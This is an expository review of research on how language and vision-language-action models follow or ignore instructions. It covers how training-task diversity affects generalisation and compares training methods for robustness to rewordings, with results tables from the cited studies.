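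Letting a model think first seems to help. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on requests that go against the habits of instruction tuning. In one type of request, the model is given a list of easy questions and told to get a certain number wrong. In English, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 14.3% on this type, and the version that thinks before answering scored 57.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 93.9%.

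*Inverse IFEval* attributes the habit to tuning data in which people nearly always write correct, neatly formatted answers. Thinking didn't help with every type of request, however. On multiple-choice questions with no correct option, where the model was supposed to point this out, the thinking version of the same Qwen model scored 11.1% and the ordinary version 27.0%. Thinking may help a model carry out an odd but explicit request without necessarily helping it notice a problem that nobody has mentioned.

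### The right answer in a different form

Many people want a correct answer in an unusual form. In *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added simple instructions of this kind to five question-answering benchmarks. Depending on the instruction, the model had to print the text of the correct option instead of its label, print the answer in capitals, write it backwards, or add one to it if it was a number. The models had 1 to 405 billion parameters, and all had to reason before answering.

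The table shows the proportion of exactly correct responses. The fourth column averages five groups of instructions that change the answer or the list of options.

| Model | Print the label | Print the text | Other instructions | Relative loss from first score to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 67.7% |
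| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 36.2% |

The relative losses make the effect of size look very large. In absolute terms, the smallest Qwen model lost 0.33 and the 72-billion-parameter one lost 0.30, but the smallest model had almost nothing left to lose. Llama-3.2-1B is even less informative, because it scored only 0.10 when asked for a label and then lost 87.6% of that. (For Llama-3.1-405B, the paper gives a relative loss of 41.0%, but its losses on the five groups average about 49%.)

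Some of these instructions are also difficult to carry out. A model may try to write the answer backwards, as instructed, and still misspell it. Printing an option's text is a cleaner test because it takes no more knowledge than printing the label. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than half its score on this test, while GPT-4o lost about 5%. Murthy and colleagues noticed that some models still printed labels, the usual response to a multiple-choice question.

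Other failures don't fit this explanation. When Llama-3.2-1B had to change the text of an answer, nearly 48% of its responses matched none of the errors the researchers had anticipated, which they take as a sign of a more severe breakdown. Models' scores also typically fell by 5–20% when an added instruction didn't apply, such as being told to add one to any numerical answer when the answer was a word. A model that ignored the added instruction would have scored the same as before.

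### Early warnings

Researchers noticed similar behaviour soon after the first instruction-tuned models appeared. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on entailment, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. They put proper, misleading or irrelevant instructions between the two texts and scored every answer as an entailment judgement.

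T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, was 78% accurate at judging whether one text follows from another when asked "Are we justified in saying" the second text. It was just as accurate when asked "Is that grammatically correct?" instead. All the texts were grammatical, so answering that question correctly would have meant saying "yes" every time and scoring only 52.7%. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. T0++ did better with proper instructions overall, so the grammar question is one of the worst examples of it ignoring an instruction.

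T0's training excluded entailment, so T0++ was not repeating an exact task from training. A pair of texts and a yes-or-no answer may have led it to perform a similar task it had learned. Flan-T5's good scores with familiar instructions for the wrong task could have a similar cause.

Webson and Pavlick argue that models do not ignore their prompts completely, but in their experiments the wording often affected models for reasons other than its meaning. When trained on a few examples, models learned faster with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading instruction, and most also learned faster than they did with no instruction. But irrelevant text, such as a sentence about boiling fish flakes for too long, worked as well as a proper instruction.

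In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) studied what a model learns from instructions during tuning. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions. In one version, they reduced each classification task's definition to a list of permitted labels and deleted most other tasks' definitions. This model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one tuned and tested with full definitions.

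The prompts also contained two worked examples, which makes this result less surprising. Gu and colleagues found with the same collection that examples can show the task without a definition. The definition may therefore have added little information, and training may have done little to teach the model to use it.

Before tuning, the model gave a permitted label on only 27% of classification questions and was correct on about 13%. Tuning on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Random guessing among the permitted labels scores 42.6%, so nearly all of this early improvement in accuracy could have come from learning to answer with a permitted label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which is higher than guessing would explain.

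Kung and Peng got different results with Alpaca-7B, whose tuning data covered a wide range of user-style requests. When they shortened or removed the task definitions at test time, its score on tasks that require written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even with a worked example in the prompt. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points. Alpaca therefore used the instructions, but mainly on tasks where a list of labels could not replace them.

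### Robots that already know what to do

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model, often with only a few billion parameters, on recorded demonstrations. Demonstrators tend to repeat one task in each scene, so a model can often infer the command from the image alone. In the extreme case, the image *x* fully determines the command *i*, and the conditional entropy H(*i* | *x*) is zero.

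The test tasks in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined models that succeed on over 90% of these test tasks. When they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made nearly the same movement. It also reached for the salad dressing after they had removed it from the scene. The researchers give these as examples and don't report how often such things happened.

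Lian and colleagues trained a robot model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, without any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO.

| Part of LIBERO | Success with instructions (%) | Success without instructions (%) |
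|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

Each scene in the first three parts has only one task, but Goal uses the same scene for several, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the image alone isn't enough to determine the task. This contrast is the best evidence that the instruction becomes unnecessary because the training data is unambiguous.

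A developer watching the training loss could easily miss the problem. On a collection of real robot recordings, the loss was 0.13 for a model without instructions and 0.08 for one with them. But when Lian and colleagues tested the models in an unfamiliar simulated environment, the one without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded 55% of the time.

Even if a model can learn tasks without instructions, a model trained with them may still use them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore took models trained with instructions and tested them without any. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. On Goal, success fell to about 10% or lower for all three, so even OpenVLA-OFT relied on the instruction when the scene was ambiguous.

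Fang and colleagues also asked the models to perform a different task in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some requests involved unfamiliar objects, so part of the failure could be a lack of skill. But in one group of tasks, removing the object used in the old task doubled the average success rate on the requested ones, from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had kept the models from completing some tasks they could do.

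### When the robot reads the instruction but not the scene

A robot can repeat a familiar movement without ignoring the command. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else.

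These three models used the instruction only to select a memorised location. Their behaviour had collapsed towards p(*y* | *i*) and depended too little on the current image. This seems to conflict with Fang's finding that π0.5 usually completed the scene's old task. The results may differ because many of Fang's requests involved objects that were entirely new or had only been in the background during training, so π0.5 had no memorised location for them.

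When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the image followed it to the new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. Blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the action raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, while blocking the connection that runs through the image lowered it to zero. The model could evidently locate the object but usually relied on the memorised location instead. In the original scenes, blocking the direct connection made almost no difference, because both connections directed the arm to the same place.

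Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how different changes to the wording affect the internal workings of π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. They changed the instruction, restored the original internal values at one layer, and checked how much the error in the predicted movement changed. Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to reversed directions, such as "left" instead of "right", but much less to synonyms and to the names of objects that weren't in the scene.

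Naming a missing object had about the same effect on GR00T as using a synonym, although a model can sensibly ignore only the synonym. The result for directions is less certain for π0.5, because much of the analysis used a faster approximation that barely correlated with the exact method in that model (r = 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T). For reversed directions, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

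The error in this study is always the distance from the original demonstration. If it increases when "left" is changed to "right", the word influenced the movement, but the robot would not necessarily have gone in the correct direction. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that fine-tuned robot models rely almost entirely on vision and behave nearly the same with an empty instruction. They consider the two findings compatible, since an instruction can change a model's internal calculations without changing whether the robot completes its usual task.

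## How many different tasks the training data must contain

A model can fall back on a familiar task when the training data never requires it to read the instruction. Adding tasks should make this harder, because a model that memorises has to store something new for each task, while a general skill at following instructions would cover them all. Natural tasks make it hard to measure how many tasks a model needs before it learns this skill, because they overlap, vary in difficulty and often resemble something in the pretraining data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided these problems in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. They had published the first of these experiments in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*.

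### A million examples, divided in different ways

The instruction is a rule x → y, where x and y are strings of lowercase letters, and the input is a third string, z. The correct output is z with the leftmost copy of x replaced by y. For example, the rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi" and leaves the second "iss" unchanged. Each rule counts as a separate task.

The model is a six-layer transformer with roughly 5 million parameters. It always trains on 1,000,000 examples, which combine I rules with S strings per rule:

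I × S = 1,000,000.

Each rule gets 5,000 examples when there are 200 rules and ten when there are 100,000. The test consists of 100,000 examples whose rules never appeared in training.

Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply unseen ones, while models trained on fewer than 300 never did, however many examples they had of each rule. The change came sharply at around 400 rules, though both papers also give the threshold as 500 in places. In the main experiments the patterns were 20 letters long, which allows about 2 × 10²⁸ different patterns, so a model that has seen only 1,000 of them and can handle the rest must have learned the operation itself.

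### Why a few rules can be memorised

With 300 rules, two methods give perfect answers on the training data. The general method is to find x in z and copy y into its place. The other is to memorise the 300 pairs, recognise a known pattern in z and write its partner from memory. More examples of the same rules don't favour either method, because they differ only in the letters around the pattern. Adding a rule gives the memorising method one more pair to store but leaves the general method unchanged.

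In this experiment z always contains x, and a particular 20-letter pattern is very unlikely to appear by chance. A model that has memorised every training rule could therefore identify the right one from z alone, without using the instruction. By the information-theoretic bound used earlier to explain robot failures, using the instruction has almost no benefit here, even with 1,000 rules, but the models trained on 1,000 rules still learned to use it.

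The threshold may exist because training settles on whichever method the model can learn faster, and memorising takes longer with every added rule. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy and say that their results lack a theory. The model is probably not running out of memory at the threshold. Each rule consists of two 20-letter strings, which contain about 188 bits, so 400 rules contain about 75,000 bits, very little for 5 million parameters.

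### Harder versions of the test

In a second version, 10% to 50% of the training examples had strings that did not contain x, and the correct response was to return z unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned *every* string unchanged, which would score 50% on a test where the rule applied to half the strings. Copying is a natural fallback because it is the most common single behaviour in the data. With 100 rules and 10% inapplicable cases, the data contain about 11 times as many examples of copying as of any one replacement. Models trained on about 400 rules or more also made the replacements correctly, and the proportion of inapplicable cases hardly mattered.

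The variety of the inputs also mattered. Zhang and colleagues varied how many copies of x each training string contained, then tested the models on strings with 1 to 20 copies. The table shows accuracy on unseen rules.

| Copies of x in the training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
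| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With 500 rules, varied strings raised accuracy from almost nothing to 0.62. Models trained on 200 rules still failed, however varied the strings were. The number of rules a model needs therefore depends on how varied the inputs are, and extra examples per rule can help, but not if they are all alike.

Training on many rules can also fail if the rules are too similar. Zhang and colleagues restricted the patterns to one of three families: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) and mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). Models trained on one family with many repetitions could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on patterns with fewer repetitions was zero. Training on repeated letters and repeated blocks together didn't help, but training on all three families did. The models could then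 also handle unrestricted patterns, provided they had seen enough rules; 500 were too few, while 5,000 gave high accuracy.

A developer could train a model on thousands of rules from one family, test it on unseen rules from that family, and wrongly conclude that it had learned to replace strings in general. It is less clear that three families are necessary, because the only pair Zhang and colleagues describe is the one without mirrored blocks. Combining mirrored blocks with just one of the other families might have been enough.

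Real collections usually have a few very large tasks and many small ones. When Zhang and colleagues divided the million examples unevenly among 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the imbalance became large. With 10,000 rules or more, the imbalance did little harm. They reason that rare rules hardly appear in training, so 1,000 uneven rules have the effect of fewer than 500 even ones. But having few examples doesn't by itself make a rule useless, because models given 100,000 rules learned from about ten examples of each. Perhaps the very common rules lower accuracy by making memorisation more effective during training.

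Replacing a string is too easy to be a useful test for a pretrained model, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B an instruction with a word to find in a sentence, a replacement word and a number. The model had to shift each letter of the replacement along the alphabet by that number before inserting it, so "dog" with the number 3 became "grj". Every training set had 40,000 examples, and in 40% of them the word was missing from the sentence. Llama also learned only to return the sentence unchanged when the training set had too few different instructions, but it learned the full operation when there were more. It had already learned to replace words and shift letters in pretraining, but it needed varied instructions to combine the two reliably.

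### Using part of a budget for other tasks

The string experiments suggest that a developer who wants a good coding model should perhaps not tune it only on code. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two pretrained coding models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the total at 20,000 examples and replaced some coding examples with general requests from Alpaca's tuning data. The scores are the average percentage of problems solved on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and stricter versions of both.

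| Coding examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 10% general data, and the benefit shrank as the share grew. The gains were small, and for DeepSeek-Coder they came mostly from HumanEval, where the model solved ten more of the 164 problems when trained on the 10% mixture than on code alone. On the ordinary version of MBPP, it scored slightly lower with the mixture.

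Adding a third type of data, worked reasoning problems, gave mixed results. With 18,000 coding examples, dividing the remaining 2,000 equally between general requests and reasoning raised CodeQwen's score from 68.1 to 68.5. With 17,000, dividing the remaining 3,000 equally lowered it from 67.9 to 67.1. In an experiment with 75,000 examples, 2,500 examples from the two outside sources raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 66.4 to 68.4, but 15,000 lowered it to 65.9.

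All these tests require writing code, as did most of the training examples. The results show that a little variety in the training data can improve coding performance, but too much displaces useful coding examples. The tests don't measure whether the models improved at tasks outside the training data.

### Natural tasks give a slope instead of a step

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran a large-scale test on held-out natural tasks. They kept 12 whole categories of task for testing and removed training tasks that shared a dataset with any test task, which left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. They then tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on random subsets of the training tasks.

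Scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, and were still rising at 757 tasks. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help further. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4. Training on about six times as many tasks therefore made up for using a model about a quarter of the size.

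Adding tasks helps more than adding examples, as in the string experiments, but the curve has a different shape. All string rules use the same operation, so a model that learns it can apply every rule. Natural tasks require many different skills. If each skill appears suddenly at its own threshold, the average over 119 test tasks will still look like a smooth slope. ROUGE-L also gives partial credit for partly correct answers, which would smooth the curve further.

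The extra tasks also may not have taught the models to read instructions, because the default prompts included two worked examples, which can often substitute for a definition. Wang and colleagues also trained separate models with only definitions or only examples. When tested with only a definition, the model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while those trained on examples alone scored 22 to 24. All of these models had trained on the same tasks, so task diversity did little to teach a model to follow written definitions if its training prompts had not included any.

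### Counting tasks or getting closer to the test

Random subsets have another weakness. A larger subset contains more tasks, but it is also more likely to contain one that closely resembles the test task. Suppose 1% of the available training tasks are close relatives of a particular test task. The chance that a random set of n tasks includes at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 8% for 8 tasks, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. If a model could do the test task only after training on a close relative, average scores would still rise smoothly with the number of tasks. Holding out whole categories makes close relatives rarer but doesn't remove them all. The same doubt applies to the gains from adding tasks in OPT-IML and the Flan Collection.

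To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to control which tasks go into the training set. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 arithmetic tasks, such as adding numbers or summing the digits of a number. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a new task, finding the predecessor of a number (n − 1). The most similar task, finding the successor (n + 1), is in the set of eight tasks but not the set of four.

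| Training before the 20 examples | Correct predecessors (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3 |
| 8 tasks, with successor | 72.2 |
| The same 8 tasks with successor removed | 16.6 |
| 16 tasks, with successor | 21.0 |
| The same 16 tasks, trained for twice as long | 36.1 |

Removing one related task lowered the score by 56 points, even though the other seven then received more training. Scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation over three runs of more than 10 points for both versions of the eight-task set, but the drop was much larger.

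Doubling the number of tasks from 8 to 16 was almost as harmful. Each model trained for the same total time, so each of the 16 tasks got half as many examples, and the models learned some of them less well. Accuracy on addition, for example, fell from 86% to 35%. A 16-task model trained for twice as long got as many examples per task as the eight-task model, but still scored only half as high on predecessors. Having fewer examples per task therefore explains some of the loss, but the additional tasks probably also interfered in some other way.

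Training on a related task doesn't guarantee success either. Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a third. Both steps are among the 16 training tasks, but the eight-task model was only 8.2% accurate at modular addition after 20 examples. It scored zero on sorting.

Meng and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Without any examples of a new type of question, models trained on 16 types were 16.7% accurate, compared with 12.3% for models trained on one type. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.8%. This is a harsh test, because a single token names each type of question, and the token for a new type had never appeared in training, so it was as meaningless to the model as the invented word "dax". A written instruction made of familiar words would give the model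 at least some information about the task.

Training on more tasks did improve the models' internal representations. Meng and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts an answer from a model's internal vectors. On unseen integer tasks, the probe's R² (where 1 means perfect prediction) rose from 0.20 for models trained on one task to 0.37 for those trained on 16. A model can therefore contain more of the information a new task needs and still fail at it.

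### A theory of coverage

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a result that separates the number of tasks from what they cover. In their setup, each task is a vector w, each input is a vector u, and the correct output is w·u plus random noise with variance σ². The model has to infer w from worked examples in the prompt and predict the output for a new u.

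The training tasks come from several families, and each family consists of all the combinations of a few fixed directions. Together, the families span a space of q dimensions. Kwon and colleagues study a simplified one-layer transformer, trained as well as possible and given very long prompts. They prove that its average squared error on any task within the span is σ², the lowest possible. This includes combinations of families that had zero probability in training. If the test tasks instead come from a space tilted away from the span by an angle θ, the error is

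q sin²θ + σ².

At 30 degrees, the extra error is already a quarter of its maximum.

Suppose tasks are directions in three-dimensional space, with one family pointing east or west and another pointing north or south. A model trained on both families can handle every direction along the ground but fails on a task that points straight up. Adding one family with an upward component would help, but adding a thousand more tasks along the ground would not.

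The same theory explains why training on related families can be faster. The model first learns the directions that the families share, which helps it learn the remaining directions faster. For two families, the main part of the training time falls by at most about 17%, and it doesn't fall at all if the families share no directions.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a standard GPT-2-style transformer, including with some curved functions. The theory also loosely fits the string experiments, in which thousands of rules from one family were less useful than a mixture of rules from three families. But the theory's tasks are vectors that the model infers from examples, and nobody knows how to calculate the span of a set of written instructions. The theory can explain why the number of tasks is a poor measure of diversity, but developers can't use it to choose which task to add next.

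### Diversity against quantity in larger models

Diversity of training data can also matter more than quantity for models that call tools, such as a search engine or a medical database. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to expand the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B. One kept the number of examples at 12,000 and widened the range of tools from one subject area to four. The other used only web search and browsing, and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The first approach consistently did better on nine benchmarks outside the training data, with a quarter of the data.

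However, the two approaches also differ in their tasks. The diverse data cover finance and medicine, as do several of the benchmarks, so some of the advantage probably comes from training on material closer to the test. A second comparison starts from finance in both cases. Choosing new combinations of the same financial tools gave limited gains that soon levelled off, while adding tools from other subjects kept raising scores. This is better evidence that new kinds of tool matter more than new combinations of old ones, but adding other subjects also brings the training data closer to the test.

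Chen and colleagues also show that narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks. WebExplorer-8B, a model built on Qwen3-8B for web research, scored 50.0 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, compared with 22.4 for the original model. On a test with medical records, it scored 17.8, while the original scored 38.4.

In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found weaker evidence for task diversity. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on up to ten optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. They then tested it on five unrelated benchmarks of logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. The average score rose from 50.4 before training to 53.0 after training on three problems. It was 52.9 with five problems, 53.1 with seven and 53.6 with ten.

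Li and colleagues conclude that task diversity matters more for generalisation than the amount of data. But training on three problems produced about four-fifths of the improvement, and adding seven more raised the average by only 0.6 points. In a separate experiment, the best run trained on the shortest-route problem alone averaged 52.9, 0.7 points below the ten-problem model.

The training method made a much bigger difference. When Li and colleagues trained the same model to imitate good solutions to all ten problems, its average score on the unrelated benchmarks fell from 50.4 to 38.4, and its IFEval score fell from 73.5 to 55.8.

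## Training on many phrasings, and objectives that reward consistency

A model can train on hundreds of tasks but on only one wording of each. Choi found that fine-tuning on a single fixed instruction made small models less sensitive to rewordings of that one task. The methods in this section are meant to help a model handle rewordings of any task, including new ones.

### Three kinds of remedy

Suppose the instructions *i*₁, …, *i*_K all ask for the same task. The simplest remedy is to train on all of them and minimise

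(1/K) Σ_k −log p(*y* | *i*_k, *x*).

This is the ordinary loss averaged over phrasings. It rewards the right answer under each phrasing but never compares the answers with each other.

A consistency penalty does compare them. Let p and q be the model's probabilities for the next token under two phrasings of the same request. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible tokens.

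Take a favourable film review, and suppose that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 when asked "Is this film review positive?" For the restructured request ("If the film review below is positive, answer yes…"), it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

In the other direction, KL(q‖p) is 0.311. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average m, which is 0.75 and 0.25:

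JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ≈ ½ (0.072 + 0.054) ≈ 0.063.

The penalty is zero when the distributions match and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the correct answer was "yes" but the model gave it a probability of only 0.1 under both phrasings, the penalty would be zero even though both answers would be wrong. Developers therefore multiply the penalty by a weight λ and add it to the ordinary loss instead of using it alone. But the ordinary loss already pushes both distributions towards "yes", so the penalty may have little effect on the training examples.

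The third remedy, a contrastive loss, compares the model's internal vectors instead of its outputs. Let h be the vector for an instruction, input and response. The vector h⁺ belongs to the same input and response with a paraphrased instruction, and each h⁻ belongs to a different input with a different response. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. With a single h⁻, similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the other input give a loss of 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises it to 2.13. Training therefore pulls paraphrases together and pushes different inputs apart.

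### Gains in the original tests

In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun and colleagues tried a KL penalty to reduce the losses they had measured. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase the instructions of about 1,000 training examples per model. They then trained a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed before the instruction like extra tokens, without changing the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench tasks with the graduate students' new instructions.

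| Training on the paraphrases | Flan-T5, 3 billion | Alpaca, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| All weights | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| All weights, with penalty | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with penalty | 53.7 | 46.6 |

The soft prompt had almost no effect without the penalty. With the penalty, the gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Training all of Flan-T5's weights lowered its score by almost 10 points, probably because 1,000 examples are too few to retrain a whole model safely.

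Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used the JS penalty in a method called PPCL. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and details such as the time. They varied the user's request, not the developer's instruction, using synonyms, paraphrases and words that sound alike.

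PPCL recovered an average of 59% of the lost performance on intents and 69% on details. Most of this came from ordinary training on the varied requests, which recovered about 46% and 49% without the penalty. The penalty alone recovered only 5–19%. Adding the penalty mainly reduced the amount of data needed, since ordinary training required roughly ten times as many varied requests to recover 58% and 59%.

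Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the contrastive method, CoIN, in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*. They trained Alpaca on 25 datasets and tested it with unseen instructions for tasks it had trained on. They report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary tuning on the same data, though the scores in their results table give about 2.9. The gain was 4.4 points when a program had replaced words in the instruction, but only 1.5 for paraphrases.

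CoIN also helped much more with judging grammar (6.3 points) and detecting paraphrases (5.4) than with classifying sentiment (1.4). Yan and colleagues suggest that CoIN's loss helps with the first two directly, because it separates inputs with different answers. If so, part of the gain came from doing those tasks better, not from understanding new instructions.

### Four ways to fill a batch

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) make the most thorough comparison of these methods in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They started with pretrained Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained them on 48 datasets, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types absent from training. Each dataset had several human-written templates. One test item begins "My view of the movie screen was blocked", and its eight templates ask for the likelier cause in different ways.

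Training uses batches, groups of examples whose combined loss determines one update to the weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of building them:

- *Single:* each dataset has only one template.
- *All shuffled:* all templates and examples are mixed at random.
- *All in one batch:* each example appears under all its templates in the same batch.
- *One at a time:* every example in a batch has the same template, and the template changes from batch to batch.

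The table gives two Rouge-L scores for each model. The first is the average over all templates, and the second uses only the worst template for each test dataset.

| Training (average / worst) | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
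| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Using one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 on the small Llama and from 0.308 to 0.449 on the small Qwen. Some of the gain comes from longer training, because more templates mean more updates. Training the single-template models for five passes through the data instead of one raised their worst scores to 0.242 and 0.354, about a fifth of the gain for Llama and a third for Qwen.

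Much of the rest seems to be about the form of the answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by which of the listed answers they gave the highest probability. By that measure, using one template per batch raised the small Llama's worst-template accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and the small Qwen's stayed at about 43%. Training on many phrasings apparently taught these models to write an answer in the expected form whatever the wording, but helped them much less in picking the right one. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because a deployed model has to write its answers. That is a fair reason, but the gains are very different under the two measures.

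The benefit was also less reliable in the larger models. Every method improved Qwen3-8B's performance on its worst templates, but every method except CoIN made Llama-3.1-8B's worse. Llama-3.1-8B had less room to improve because its worst-template score was already 0.519 after single-template training.

Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 57% of the average score with single-template training and, based on the published scores, about 40–47% with the other methods. Three of the test datasets have only 56 to 104 examples, so picking the best and worst of up to 15 templates will exaggerate the gap somewhat. Even so, a user who happens to choose a bad wording can expect a much worse result than one who chooses a good wording.

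These tests combine new wordings with new tasks. When the task is familiar, extra phrasings may help more. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot model whose success rate fell 8.0 points on paraphrased commands. After training on other paraphrases, it fell only 2.0 points. A comparison model that trained further without paraphrases still fell 7.2 points. The model trained on paraphrases still failed when given the wrong instruction, so it had not learned to ignore the words.

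### Do the templates pull against each other?

Sadrieh and Štefánik suspected that putting every template of an example in one batch makes learning harder. They computed a separate gradient for each template in the two Llama models. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss fastest. For 57% of the trainable parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, the gradients of at least two templates gave opposite directions. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which process the wording most directly.

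These percentages overstate the conflict between templates. If the signs were random, at least two of five templates would have gradients with opposite signs on 94% of parameters. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was about 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. Averaging them cancelled 18–20% of their size.

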